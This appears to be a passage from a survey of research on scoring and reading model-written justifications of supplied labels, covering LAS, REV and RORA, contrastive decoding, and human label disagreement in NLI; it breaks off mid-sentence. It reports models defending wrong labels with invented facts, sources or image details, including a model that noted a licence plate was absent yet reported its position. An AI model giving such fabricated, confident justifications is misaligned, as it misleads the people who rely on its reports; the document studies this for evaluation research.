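The result depends on which answer *a* stands for. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the observer guesses the answer that the explaining model gave. A variant called rationale quality (RQ) uses the gold label instead. With RQ, a persuasive defence of a wrong label can only lower the score, since it leads the observer away from the gold label. If the score is meant to measure how well a text supports the label supplied in the prompt, *a* must be that label.

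Wang and colleagues used the measure on justifications of supplied labels, all of them gold. They gave GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, a question with its gold answer and asked for a rationale. They then changed the model's word selection to favour words that were more probable given the gold answer than given a wrong one. This raised the simulatability gain on all four of their datasets. Human judges also said that 63 percent of the new rationales supported the answer, up from 48 percent. The score therefore rose when the text depended more on the supplied label, which is close to what anchoring scores measure directly. The procedure does not require the label to be true, and the researchers also used it with wrong answers to make training data.

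### Label leakage and LAS

The simplest way for a justification to help an observer guess the label is to name it. An observer who reads "The label is contradiction" will always guess correctly, even though the sentence explains nothing. Researchers call this *label leakage*. It also affects human ratings. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from 1 to 5, the best predictor of the rating was whether the observer model could guess the label from the explanation alone.

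Their leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) sorts explanations into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer guesses the label correctly from it without seeing the question. The researchers compute the simulatability gain within each group and take the plain average:

LAS = ½ × (gain among non-leaking explanations + gain among leaking explanations).

A system can no longer reach a high score just by leaking more often, because each group counts for half the score, however many explanations it contains. With one system's explanations, the observer guessed 99.97 percent of the NLI answers, but the LAS was only 4.3 points, about the same as for human-written explanations.

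Hase and colleagues point out that leaking is not always a fault. A good argument often makes its conclusion obvious, and they estimate that 97 percent of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak the label. The remaining 3 percent determine half the LAS score, so each non-leaking explanation counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. Within the leaking group, LAS does not distinguish an argument that leads to the label from a sentence that merely states it.

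### Subtracting the vacuous justification

REV, which Chen and colleagues proposed, compares each text with a vacuous justification of the same label. A program combines the item and the label into a plain statement, b. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer "refrigerator", b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluator model sees only b, and another sees b together with the text r. The score is

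REV = log P(a | r, b) − log P(a | b),

where P is the probability that the evaluator gives to the label. A positive score means that the text adds support for the label beyond the vacuous statement. A score of zero means that it adds nothing, and a negative score means that it points elsewhere.

The weakness is that b often reveals the label. If the evaluator is already almost certain after reading b, even a good argument can barely raise the probability. Jiang and colleagues make this objection, and it may help to explain Chen and colleagues' own results. Human explanations scored 0.79 on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, but only 0.08 on e-SNLI, where b states outright that the premise implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to e-SNLI's many template-like explanations, and both causes could contribute.

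### Removing the leak

Jiang and colleagues' own score, RORA, drops b and tries to make the evaluator ignore the leak, in three steps:

1. A small classifier learns to guess labels from the explanations alone. Because it is too simple to follow an argument, it relies on giveaway words. The researchers trace its guesses back to individual words and flag the influential ones.
2. A second model rewrites the flagged passages once for each possible label and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. One copy of an explanation might now end with "The answer is True" and another with "The answer is False", but the label to guess stays the same in both.
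3. An evaluator trains on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on anything that predicts the label in some copies but not in others. The giveaway words no longer help, so it learns to ignore them.

The score is the average of

log P(a | q, r) − log P₀(a | q),

where P comes from this evaluator and P₀ from one that sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues compared the scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions whose answers require several facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers also made leaky and vacuous versions. The rows below use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a row.

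| Score | Human explanation | Human explanation plus "The answer is True" | Question and answer restated | "The answer is True" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA ranks both texts with real content above both texts without it. It also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters did. Its scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV), so it works better for comparing sets of explanations than for judging a single one.

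All these scores are harder to interpret when a model objects to the label instead of justifying it. One StrategyQA item asks whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers, a Los Angeles baseball team, to the White Sox in Chicago. The gold label is "True", presumably because the wall is long enough. When asked to explain that label, GPT-3.5 replied that it could give no rationale because the answer was not accurate. An evaluator that reads such a reply would probably become less likely to choose the supplied label, so the objection would lower the model's average just as a failed argument would. Researchers who use these scores on wrong labels should count objections separately.

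### The bus stop example in numbers

Take the vacuous justification and the specific argument about standing still, both written for the wrong label "contradiction". All the probabilities here are invented.

Suppose an evaluator that sees only the pair gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.05. Adding the vacuous text raises this to 0.95 because the text names the label, and adding the specific text instead raises it to 0.80. The evaluator would predict "contradiction" from either text alone, so both leak. For REV, suppose the probability is 0.90 with the plain statement b, still 0.90 when the vacuous text is added to b, and 0.96 when the specific text is added instead. For RORA, suppose an evaluator trained not to rely on giveaway words stays at 0.05 with the vacuous text but reaches 0.30 with the specific one.

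| Score | Vacuous text | Specific text |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in correct guesses | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Gain in log probability, leak included | ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 | ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 |
| Contribution to LAS | 1, in the leaking group | 1, in the leaking group |
| REV | ln(0.90/0.90) = 0 | ln(0.96/0.90) = 0.06 |
| RORA | ln(0.05/0.05) = 0 | ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79 |

Counting correct guesses does not separate the two texts, and log probability with the leak included scores the vacuous one higher. REV scores the specific text only slightly higher, because even an evaluator certain of the label would give it just ln(1/0.90) = 0.11. RORA separates them clearly. But the specific text still argues for a wrong label, and its high score means only that it gives an evaluator a reason to choose "contradiction".

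A sound justification of the right label would probably score lower. Suppose the evaluator gives "neutral" a probability of 0.85 from the pair alone and 0.95 after reading that the woman might be going anywhere. RORA would then be ln(0.95/0.85) = 0.11, far below the 1.79 for the bad argument. The gain in correct guesses would be zero, because the evaluator would already guess "neutral" from the pair alone. Wrong labels start from a lower probability, so their justifications can raise it more.

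Real scores also don't track truth. Chen and colleagues used REV to score the reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google model, wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77 percent correctly and LaMDA 59 percent, but LaMDA's average REV score was higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.92. For each model, the scores were similar for right and wrong answers. In another test, the researchers added random noise to a smaller model's input until it made mistakes. Asked what happens to someone who does housework all day, the model first chose the gold answer, "get tired", and its explanation scored 1.36. With enough noise, it chose "backache", and its explanation, which defined backache as being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line, scored 1.33.

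Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV can give high scores to explanations of wrong answers and does not check facts, and Jiang and colleagues say that RORA does not test for factual accuracy either. A justification that cites an invented detail, such as a suitcase, could therefore score as well as one that cites a real detail. Error verifiability is a separate property that measures whether a justification helps readers notice that a label is wrong.

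### Predicting answers to other questions

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* avoids the leak by changing what the observer has to guess. The observer, GPT-5-mini, sees a passage, a question and a model's answer, then predicts how the same model will answer a different question about the passage. It does this with and without the model's explanation of the first answer. The observer sees the first answer both times, so an explanation that only repeats that answer gives it no new information.

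The experiment used 1,204 pairs of questions and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each explaining its own answers. Explanations written after the answer are the closest match to justifying a given label, and they improved exact predictions by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 points.

Much of the larger gain came from information about the passage rather than the model. One model's reasoning also helped the observer predict the other models' answers. Llama's reasoning, for instance, raised the observer's accuracy by 24 points for Llama and by an average of 18 for the other two. The step-by-step texts could help with other models because they often included what information the passage contained or lacked.

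Using a fixed template to quote the sentence that had most influenced a model's answer improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same kind of evidence as smoother prose, the improvement fell to about 2 points. A well-written justification may therefore contain less usable information than a clumsy one.

This kind of test is hard to apply to supplied labels. But showing the observer the label in both conditions could still be useful, because then the text can't help the observer merely by repeating the name of the label it defends.

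### What the scores need before they can be used on wrong labels

Rubrik's Cube and Digital Socrates compare right and wrong answers that the writers chose, so the two groups contain different questions. A study of supplied labels can avoid this by asking the model to justify both the right and the wrong label for the same item, with the same instructions. A difference in rubric scores would then be due to the label, not the difficulty of the item. The raters should not know which label is gold, or they may mark a justification down for its conclusion.

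A matched condition is not enough for the prediction-based scores, because wrong labels start with more room to rise. One remedy is to supply all three NLI labels equally often for every pair and train the evaluators to guess the supplied label. The pair alone would then not help them guess, so each label would start at a probability of one in three and have the same room to rise. REV would also need a baseline statement that doesn't name the label.

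Length needs a separate control because none of these scores adjusts for it. A longer text has more chances to mention evidence, name the label or include something that helps the observer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, quoting three influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Length can also lower a rubric rating, since an explanation with evidence can be classed as a bad commentary if it is wordy. If a model writes more when it defends a wrong label, its scores could therefore change without its arguments being any better or worse. Researchers could set the same word limit for both conditions or compare only texts of similar length.

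The scores also don't show whether the model knew the label was wrong. A vague justification of "contradiction" might come from a model that recognised "neutral" as the right label and found little to say against it, or from one that did not understand the pair. Self-scored validity cannot settle this, because a model may rate a reason as suitable for a label it would never choose. A more direct check is to have the model answer each item several times without a supplied label, then analyse the items it reliably gets right separately from the rest. These answers should come from fresh sessions, because a model that has just read an argument for a wrong answer may adopt that answer, as the models Nikeghbal and colleagues tested often did.

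## What the text contains when the label is wrong

A score can rank two justifications of "contradiction" for the bus-stop pair, but people have to read the texts and count the faults to learn what is in them. Most researchers who have done this studied related cases, in which the supplied label was correct or the model had chosen the wrong label itself. Their counts are still useful, because a fault that is just as common under correct labels is not evidence that a label is wrong.

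### Vacuous text

GPT-3's justifications were often inadequate even when the label was right. Wang and colleagues, who developed the SCOTT training method, read 100 of its justifications for StrategyQA questions. They found that 42 percent contained no information beyond the input, and 37 percent did not justify the answer.

In one example, the model was asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries and was given the answer "no". It wrote that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit, so the person would not enjoy it. Everything before the conclusion is true but irrelevant to the answer.

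Wang and colleagues put this down to words that the model finds probable whether or not it considers the answer. Their remedy, the change in word selection that raised their simulatability scores, is called *contrastive decoding*. It compares how probable each candidate token is under two different answers:

G(t) = log [ P(t | q, a\*, text so far) / P(t | q, a′, text so far) ]

Here q is the question with its solved examples, a\* is the supplied answer, and a′ is either a wrong answer or an empty string. G is positive if the supplied answer makes the token more likely. At each step the model writes the token with the highest value of

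log P(t | q, a\*, text so far) + G(t).

Ordinary *greedy* decoding uses only the first term. Adding G amounts to ranking tokens by P(t | a\*)² / P(t | a′). As an invented example, suppose "back" has a probability of 0.30 whether the answer is "no" or "yes", while "spine" has 0.20 under "no" and 0.05 under "yes". Greedy decoding picks "back". Contrastive decoding gives "back" 0.30² / 0.30 = 0.30 and "spine" 0.20² / 0.05 = 0.80, so it picks "spine". With contrastive decoding, the model wrote for the strawberry question that the spine supports the body, so a person with back pain could not pick strawberries.

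Three annotators judged 100 StrategyQA justifications from GPT-NeoX. The table shows the share that passed each test.

| How the model chose its words | Adds new information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrast with an empty answer | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The annotators agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so small differences mean little. The formula also gives higher scores to words that depend on the answer, whether or not they are true or relevant. Asked why a dozen pickles are not good for easing high blood pressure, the model wrote that the recommended daily intake of sodium is 2,400 mg and that a dozen pickles contain about 0.5 g. That is only about a fifth of the recommended intake, so the figures count in favour of the pickles. Annotators still rated this text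 above the greedy version.

All these labels were correct, so a reader who treated a vacuous justification as a sign of a wrong label would have wrongly rejected about four in ten of GPT-3's justifications. Newer models write fuller text than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, so the share has probably fallen, but a vacuous justification alone still does not show that the label is wrong.

### Forced fit and drift

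A text can also contain a definite false statement because the label requires it. In *LIREx*, Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) studied GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, after training on the human explanations in e-SNLI. They had it explain all three labels for each pair, so most of the labels were wrong. Nobody told the model to defend false labels, but it had learned to explain whichever label it received.

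In one pair, the premise is that a man plays the drums and the hypothesis is that he plays a musical instrument. The gold label is entailment. Given the label "contradiction", the model wrote "A man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument." Given "neutral", it wrote that drumming does not always involve an instrument. According to Zhao and Vydiswaran, the model negates something when the label is "contradiction" and expresses uncertainty when it is "neutral", whether or not the result is plausible. The "contradiction" explanation is nearly vacuous, since "someone doing this isn't doing that" would fit any pair.

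Some forced texts have more content. Another premise describes families queuing for a ride at an amusement park, and the hypothesis is that people are waiting to see a movie. The gold label is contradiction. When given the label "entailment", a version of the model wrote that anyone standing in a queue must be there for a movie. This text argues from a general rule that is false but would make the label right if it were true.

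Zhao and Vydiswaran's remedy was to hide the label from the model that wrote the explanation. One model saw the label and marked the words in the hypothesis that seemed relevant to it. A second model saw only the pair and the marked words, and wrote the explanation. When the label was "entailment", the second model wrote that people waiting in line are *not* waiting to see a movie, which supports the gold label instead. The first model also tended to mark words relevant to the correct label when nothing in the hypothesis obviously supported the label it was given. The researchers call this behaviour unexpected but welcome.

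We shouldn't expect the same drift from a model that can read the label, because the second model was given no label and its text followed the sentences. Kumar and colleagues' fact-checker did drift with the label "False" in its prompt, when it defended that verdict with a figure that confirmed the claim about foreign aid, but one case can't show how often this happens.

Zhao and Vydiswaran did not count spurious explanations, but they measured their effect on a classifier that read each sentence pair together with one explanation. When given the explanation that seemed most likely to be right, the classifier scored 91.8 percent with explanations from models that had not seen the label and 91.5 percent with explanations from models that had. The researchers then picked one of the three explanations at random, so two times in three it was for a wrong label. Accuracy was 91.6 percent with explanations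 from the models that had not seen the label, but fell to 85.6 percent with explanations from those that had. Explanations written to fit a wrong label therefore misled the classifier, but only on a minority of pairs, because it could still read the sentences themselves.

### Invented evidence

In NLI, a reader can check an invented detail, such as a suitcase, against one sentence. A model has more room to invent details when it lacks part of the evidence. In *NLKI*, Dutta, Mukherjee and Ghosal (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to explain answers to questions about images it could not see. The model received a machine-written caption, some retrieved facts, the question and the gold answer. Of about 1,500 sampled explanations, 51 percent contained invented or spurious details. One explanation supported a wrong label by describing apples in a picture that had none.

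The rate dropped to 18.5 percent when the researchers removed the answer from the prompt and added detailed descriptions of the image. They made both changes at once, so the drop does not show how much invention the label caused. They also tested a prompt that differed only in leaving the answer out, but did not report how many inventions it produced. At least some invention happens because the model cannot see the image. Without a label, the model wrote that a banana was behind a box when it was in front, because the caption had not mentioned the orange that was behind the box.

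In CRIC, one of the three datasets, Dutta and colleagues found that the supplied label was wrong for about 180 of 1,000 training items. They did not count inventions separately for these items. However, FLAVA, a small image model that read the explanations, gave the recorded answer to 97.3 percent of the CRIC test questions. If the test labels are as noisy as the training labels, FLAVA must have given the wrong recorded answer to at least five in six of the mislabelled questions. The explanations evidently pointed to wrong labels almost as reliably as to correct ones, even though half of the sample contained inventions. Many explanations probably named the answer, which is the leak that LAS is meant to adjust for.

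Models that can see the image also cite evidence for things that are absent. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PVFH-Bench* with 258 photographs and four questions about each. The false claim was built into the question, such as asking where the magazine is when the picture shows only a newspaper. A correct reply points out that there is no magazine or declines to choose a position. The models were not given a label or asked for a justification.

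| Question | Example | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a visible object there? | Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.36 |
| Is a similar but absent object there? | Is the magazine in the image? | 77.78 |
| Where is an unrelated absent object? | Is the bicycle on the left or the right? | 72.76 |
| Where is the similar but absent object? | Is the magazine in the upper or the lower half? | 43.51 |

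The averages cover ten models, five of which the researchers ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on the last question came on images where the same model had correctly denied that the object was there, so ignorance cannot explain those errors. They occurred most often because the model used the real object as evidence for the absent one. For example, it called the newspaper on a person's lap the magazine and reported its position.

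In another case, a model was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. The model wrote in its reasoning that there was no licence plate, but that it had to answer anyway. It then looked for signs the user might have mistaken for a plate, and answered that the plate was on the right. Reasoning made such failures more common. For the five models tested with and without reasoning, average accuracy on the last question was 60.9 percent without it and 40.2 percent with it.

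Asking a model to justify the label "magazine" would give it at least as much reason to look for a stand-in, although *PVFH-Bench* did not test this. The resulting justification could describe the paper's position, size and folds accurately, and might be wrong only in calling it a magazine.

### False steps

Arithmetic makes it possible to check each step of a justification exactly. When the model in Kunz and Kuhlmann's example defended its own answer of 0.8117 for 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54, it put the two fractions at 0.7117 and still reached 0.8117 after adding 0.54. The correct working is:

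1/7 + 1/17 ≈ 0.1429 + 0.0588 = 0.2017

0.2017 + 0.54 = 0.7417

The explanation ends with the given answer, 0.8117, but both of its steps are false. A reader can spot the second error without working out the fractions, because 0.7117 + 0.54 is more than 1 and so cannot equal 0.8117. For the addition to be correct, the fractions would have had to come to 0.8117 − 0.54 = 0.2717. Only the first step would then have been false, and a reader would have had to work out the fractions to find the error.

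One example shows only that this can happen. Kunz and Kuhlmann constructed it because their main study had found hardly any misleading explanations. In that study, three people rated GPT-4's replies to 200 ordinary instructions, and a majority judged at most one of the 137 replies that contained an explanation to be misleading. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspected that the instructions were too easy to produce wrong answers, so they used fractions that rarely appear in text for their example.

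The same fault occurs with supplied labels, including correct ones. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-NeoX the question of whether Sam Harris, an atheist, worships Shiva, along with the correct answer, "no". With greedy decoding, the model wrote that Harris is a Hindu and that Shiva is a Hindu god, then concluded that Harris does not worship Shiva. The first premise is false and the two together support "yes", so only the conclusion agrees with the supplied answer, as in the arithmetic example.

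### The same faults under correct labels

Finding false steps in half of all justifications of wrong labels shows little about the effect of wrong labels without the same count for right ones. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) provides this comparison. Models received questions with their correct answers and had to explain why the answers were right. The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two collections whose questions require linking several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. Each question came with reference reasoning that the researchers could compare with the models' text.

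The justifications often failed to match the reference, even for questions that the model had answered correctly without help. The faulty texts commonly left out key facts, followed flawed reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Giving the model the relevant evidence along with the answer helped a great deal on HotpotQA, but less, and less consistently, on MuSiQue.

An explanation that doesn't match the reference is not always wrong, since a question can have more than one valid chain of reasons. People also leave out what they expect the listener to know. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the example "He wears shorts because he is in Malta", which assumes the listener knows that Malta is warm. A broken chain is always an error, but broken chains occurred under correct labels too. Omitted facts and broken chains would therefore indicate a wrong label only if they were more frequent under wrong labels,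 which this experiment couldn't test because it had no wrong labels.

### Clues in models' own wrong labels

Two studies compared right and wrong labels, both using labels the model had chosen itself. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025), DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, labelled about 100,000 texts and explained each label. Patil also trained simple classifiers that give each word a weight for each class, showing whether the word counts for or against that class. For each text, Patil took up to five of the strongest words of each kind and measured what share of them the explanation mentioned.

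| Texts | Supporting words mentioned, right label (%) | Supporting words mentioned, wrong label (%) | Contradicting words mentioned, right label (%) | Contradicting words mentioned, wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of films, companies and the like | 51.5 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 21.1 |
| News stories | 53.4 | 47.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Film reviews | 27.7 | 21.2 | 13.0 | 19.8 |

Explanations of wrong labels mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones in all three datasets. Patil calls this pattern *support-contra asymmetry*.

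Whether a word counts as supporting or contradicting depends on which label it is compared with, and Patil is inconsistent about this. Patil uses the predicted label in the summary, the class predicted by the simple classifier in the description of the experiment, and the true label in the discussion. Suppose a favourable film review contains the words "superb" and "slow", and DeepSeek-R1 labels it negative because it is "slow". The word "slow" supports the model's label, but it contradicts the simple classifier's label if the classifier labels the review positive.

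If the asymmetry is measured relative to the classifier's class, it is unsurprising, because the model mentions words that favour its own label, and the classifier often disagrees with that label when it is wrong. A justification of a supplied wrong label would probably show the same pattern, but comparing the two labels would be enough to detect the disagreement. If the asymmetry is measured relative to the model's own label, the finding would be more interesting, because explanations of wrong labels would then contain evidence against those labels.

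In an additional test, Patil deleted the contradicting words from news stories, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose to 87.7 percent, compared with 85.4 percent when random words were deleted. This suggests that the contradicting words had been drawing the model towards wrong labels. The pattern may therefore not carry over to supplied labels. A model's own mistakes tend to start from something misleading in the text, which it can then quote, whereas a supplied label can be wrong because an annotator pressed the wrong key. A football report labelled "Business" may contain no words that a justification could use.

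In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied the style as well as the content of the reasons models gave for their labels. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled what teachers said in mathematics lessons, for example as "restating" a pupil's words or "pressing for reasoning", and gave a short reason for each label. The researchers compared the labels with those of trained educators and analysed 30,300 of the reasons.

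Reasons for wrong labels were about five times as likely to rely on hedges such as "might" or "could", and twice as likely to use words such as "think" or "realize". They were also longer for most kinds of label. Reasons for right labels contained more causal words such as "because", at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12. Contrastive words such as "but" and "however" were about equally common in both sets of reasons. Reasons for wrong labels were often fluent and complex, so a reader could not have identified them by how well they were written.

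These averages are weak evidence about any single text. If a reason is about 20 words long, a causal word appears in roughly one of every 28 reasons for right labels and one of every 42 for wrong ones. A hedging word can also come from the lesson rather than from doubt about the label. In Ahtisham and colleagues' own example of a hedged reason, "might" appears because a teacher is rephrasing a pupil's idea that a measurement might not cover the whole volume of a floating object, and nothing in the reason expresses doubt about the label.

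A classifier trained on all the words in the reasons predicted whether a label was right with an F1 of 0.83. It probably did this partly by picking up which label the reason defended, since models get some labels wrong more often than others. Within a single label, the F1 ranged from 0.86 for "pressing for accuracy" to 0.46 for "getting students to relate to another's ideas".

Within a label, the words that helped tell right reasons from wrong ones were mostly about the label's definition. "Restating" requires the teacher to repeat a pupil's words exactly, and right reasons contained "verbatim" or "exactly". One wrong reason was that the teacher had repeated a key part "for clarification, changing the words". That description is specific and possibly accurate, and a reader who knew the definition could have rejected the label from it alone. This kind of clue seems more likely than hedging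 to remain when someone else supplies the label, because a model that describes the item accurately will sometimes include the detail that rules the label out.

Hedging depends more on the request. A model that is unsure when it picks a label may hedge in its justification. But Ajwani and colleagues prompted models to convince the reader that a wrong answer was definitely correct, which discourages hedging whatever the model would have answered by itself. Doubts can also appear in the intermediate reasoning but not in the final text, as Sathyanathan and colleagues found with false presuppositions. And some labels require hedges, so a good justification of "neutral" for the woman at the bus stop has to mention that she might or might not be going to work. A check that counts hedges would flag that justification but not a confident defence of "contradiction".

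### Specific or vague

Models can find things to say for wrong labels, which makes vagueness a less useful warning. The best count of what they write comes from fact-checking. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had eleven models judge whether Chinese news claims were true and explain their verdicts, so the labels were again the models' own. Annotators compared 22,000 explanations with evidence from fact-checking sites, found flaws in 4,891, and sorted each flawed explanation into one category.

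| Main flaw | Wrong verdicts (4,463 explanations) | Right verdicts (428 explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or sources | 35% | 31% |
| Facts that conflict with the record | 28% | 17% |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | 15% | 14% |
| Too little information | 10% | 6% |
| Misreading of the claim | 7% | 16% |
| Internal contradiction | 5% | 17% |

Among the wrong verdicts, explanations that invented facts outnumbered uninformative ones by almost four to one. In one case, a model accepted a false report that a butcher had killed twelve people over a land dispute. It cited a police report and confirmation from the local government, the kinds of detail a careful reader looks for, but the police had found that no such case had occurred.

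Vague explanations were only slightly more common with wrong verdicts than with right ones. Even if overgeneralised reasoning counts as vague, the share is 24 percent with wrong verdicts and 20 percent with right ones. The table leaves out the roughly 17,000 explanations without a flaw, so it cannot show how likely a vague explanation is to accompany a wrong verdict. News claims also give models more reason to cite sources than a pair of sentences does. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues saw the opposite tendency in three of their four tasks, where wrong answers more often came without evidence.

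The evidence does not support a rule that wrong labels produce vague text. None of these researchers had a model justify both the right and the wrong label for the same items and counted how many of the texts were specific. The examples suggest that the text depends largely on the item. When there is a newspaper in the picture, a model can point to it and call it something else. When the model cannot see the picture, it can invent details, such as apples. When two plain sentences make the right label obvious, as in the drummer example, the model can do little except contradict them.

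A reader who has the item at hand can spot errors more easily in specific text. Reading the premise is enough to reject the claim about the woman's suitcase, for example. The vacuous reply contains no claim to check except the label itself.

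## Labels on which people disagree

A label that differs from the gold label can have a good justification without being an error. In one NLI pair, the premise is that a civic museum is displaying the original wax models of some river gods, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. Five annotators had all labelled the pair "neutral". For *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) then showed it to at least ten new people. "Neutral" received 73 percent of the vote and "entailment" 23 percent. One person who chose "entailment" reasoned that museums generally attract many visitors, so thousands probably come to see the models.

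"Entailment" is a contested label here because some competent annotators choose it and others give reasons for rejecting it. A label is wrong if no competent annotator would defend it after reading the item properly. A model that argues for "neutral" in one reply and "entailment" in another may therefore be right both times. Researchers who count every argument against the gold label as a failure will overstate how often models defend errors.

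### Ambiguity, values and error

Some disagreements come from the wording of the item. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with the journalist George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically palatable, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of this stance. One annotator chose "entailment" because "most pundits" could mean a very large following. Another chose "neutral" because "most" might mean two pundits out of three. Two others accepted that he had a following but disagreed about whether the stance had caused it. One of them chose "contradiction" because a single event would not win anyone a large following overnight. Annotators answered different questions about the same hypothesis in this way in 28 of the 122 pairs that Jiang and colleagues studied.

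Other disagreements come from plain errors. Among more than 1,400 explanations in the same data, the researchers found six from annotators who had misread the sentences. Each came with a label that nobody else chose for that pair. The explanations revealed the mistakes, which the unusual labels alone would not have proved, since a minority reading can be legitimate.

People can also read a text the same way but label it differently because their values differ. Whether a crude joke is offensive depends partly on what a reader thinks others should have to put up with. A justification can state the standard it uses, but it can't prove that everyone should adopt it.

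VariErr asked annotators to reconsider their labels. This helps to identify errors but does not distinguish ambiguity from a difference in values, since people may stand by their labels in both cases.

### The reasons people give and the reasons a model gave

The pairs above come from LiveNLI, a dataset that Jiang and colleagues describe in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023). Forty-eight English speakers labelled 122 pairs and explained their choices. They could choose several labels but picked only one in 83 percent of responses, so most of the disagreement was between people who had each chosen a single label.

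People also gave different reasons for the same label. In one pair, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose "contradiction" because the speaker had complained about winter, not summer. Another chose the same label, reasoning that someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Only the first reason depends on assuming that both sentences are about the same season.

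The researchers then had a version of GPT-3 choose its own label for each such pair and explain the choice. The model wrote one set of explanations after the labels and another before them, and one of the researchers judged both sets for 35 pairs.

| Property of the explanation | Written after the label (%) | Written before the label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the sentences plausibly | 77 | 75 |
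| Supports the label | 81 | 81 |
| Does more than restate the sentences | 37 | 38 |
| Adds new information | 6 | 10 |

Only about 60 percent of the explanations were both plausible and supportive of their label. Explanations for the label "contradiction" supported it 68 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the other labels. In one case, the model chose "contradiction" but wrote that the hypothesis "may or may not have been true", which is a reason for "neutral".

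The model's reasons were also less varied. For the pair about pundits, its published explanations discuss only whether "most" implies "large", not whether the stance attracted the following. These figures come from one judge, 35 pairs and a model that is now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest.

Human explanations also vary more on some tasks than on others. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019) lists templates that match most of the human explanations in e-SNLI, such as "X is a type of Y" and "X implies Y" for entailment, although nobody had told the annotators to use them. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021) reports 28 such templates.

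An explanation can follow a template and still give a good reason for the label. For example, "A drum is a type of musical instrument" follows a template, and it explains why a man playing the drums is playing an instrument. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI describe simple visual scenes, so there is often little else to say. LiveNLI used more varied sentences and told annotators to avoid stock phrases, and its explanations were on average about twice as long as those in e-SNLI.

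*LiTEx* (2025) found that explanations varied even in e-SNLI, where annotators had explained a label they were given. The researchers sorted the explanations of 1,002 pairs into eight kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning from word meanings or from everyday facts. For 61 percent of pairs, annotators had used more than one kind to explain the same label. Jiang and colleagues found such variation in only about 13 percent of their pairs, but they counted only explanations that were very different. The *LiTEx* categories are finer and separate "Tall and short are not the same" from "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time."

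*LiTEx* also gave three models the pairs with their labels and asked for several explanations. Showing the models the eight kinds of reasoning, with examples, brought their explanations closer to human ones. For GPT-4o, the average similarity in meaning rose from 0.56 to as much as 0.61, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. However, *LiTEx* compared each explanation only with the human one it matched best, so a model could score well by repeating one common human reason. The result therefore does not show that the models covered the same range of reasons as people.

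### Explaining every label to estimate the vote

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, used justifications of supplied labels to estimate how a large group of people would vote. They prompted a model once for each of the three labels, asking it to "list all possible explanations" for why a statement was true, undetermined or false, given the premise. Unlike the EVADE prompt, theirs did not tell the model it could skip a label that had no reasonable defence.

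The researchers then selected explanations in one of two ways. The *label-free* method takes one explanation for each label, regardless of how people labelled the pair. The *label-guided* method matches the number of explanations for each label to a small sample of human labels. If three annotators chose "entailment", one chose "neutral" and one chose "contradiction", it takes three explanations of "entailment" and one of each of the others. It made little difference whether the researchers took the longest explanations or the first ones the model had listed.

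Next, the model read the pair again with the selected explanations presented as comments, each ending in "so I choose" and the label. It had to pick a label, and the researchers converted its scores for the three options into a probability distribution. They averaged the results over different orders of the comments and the options, because models can be sensitive to order. They then compared the distributions for 341 pairs with the 100 votes that each pair has in ChaosNLI.

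One of their measures is *total variation distance*:

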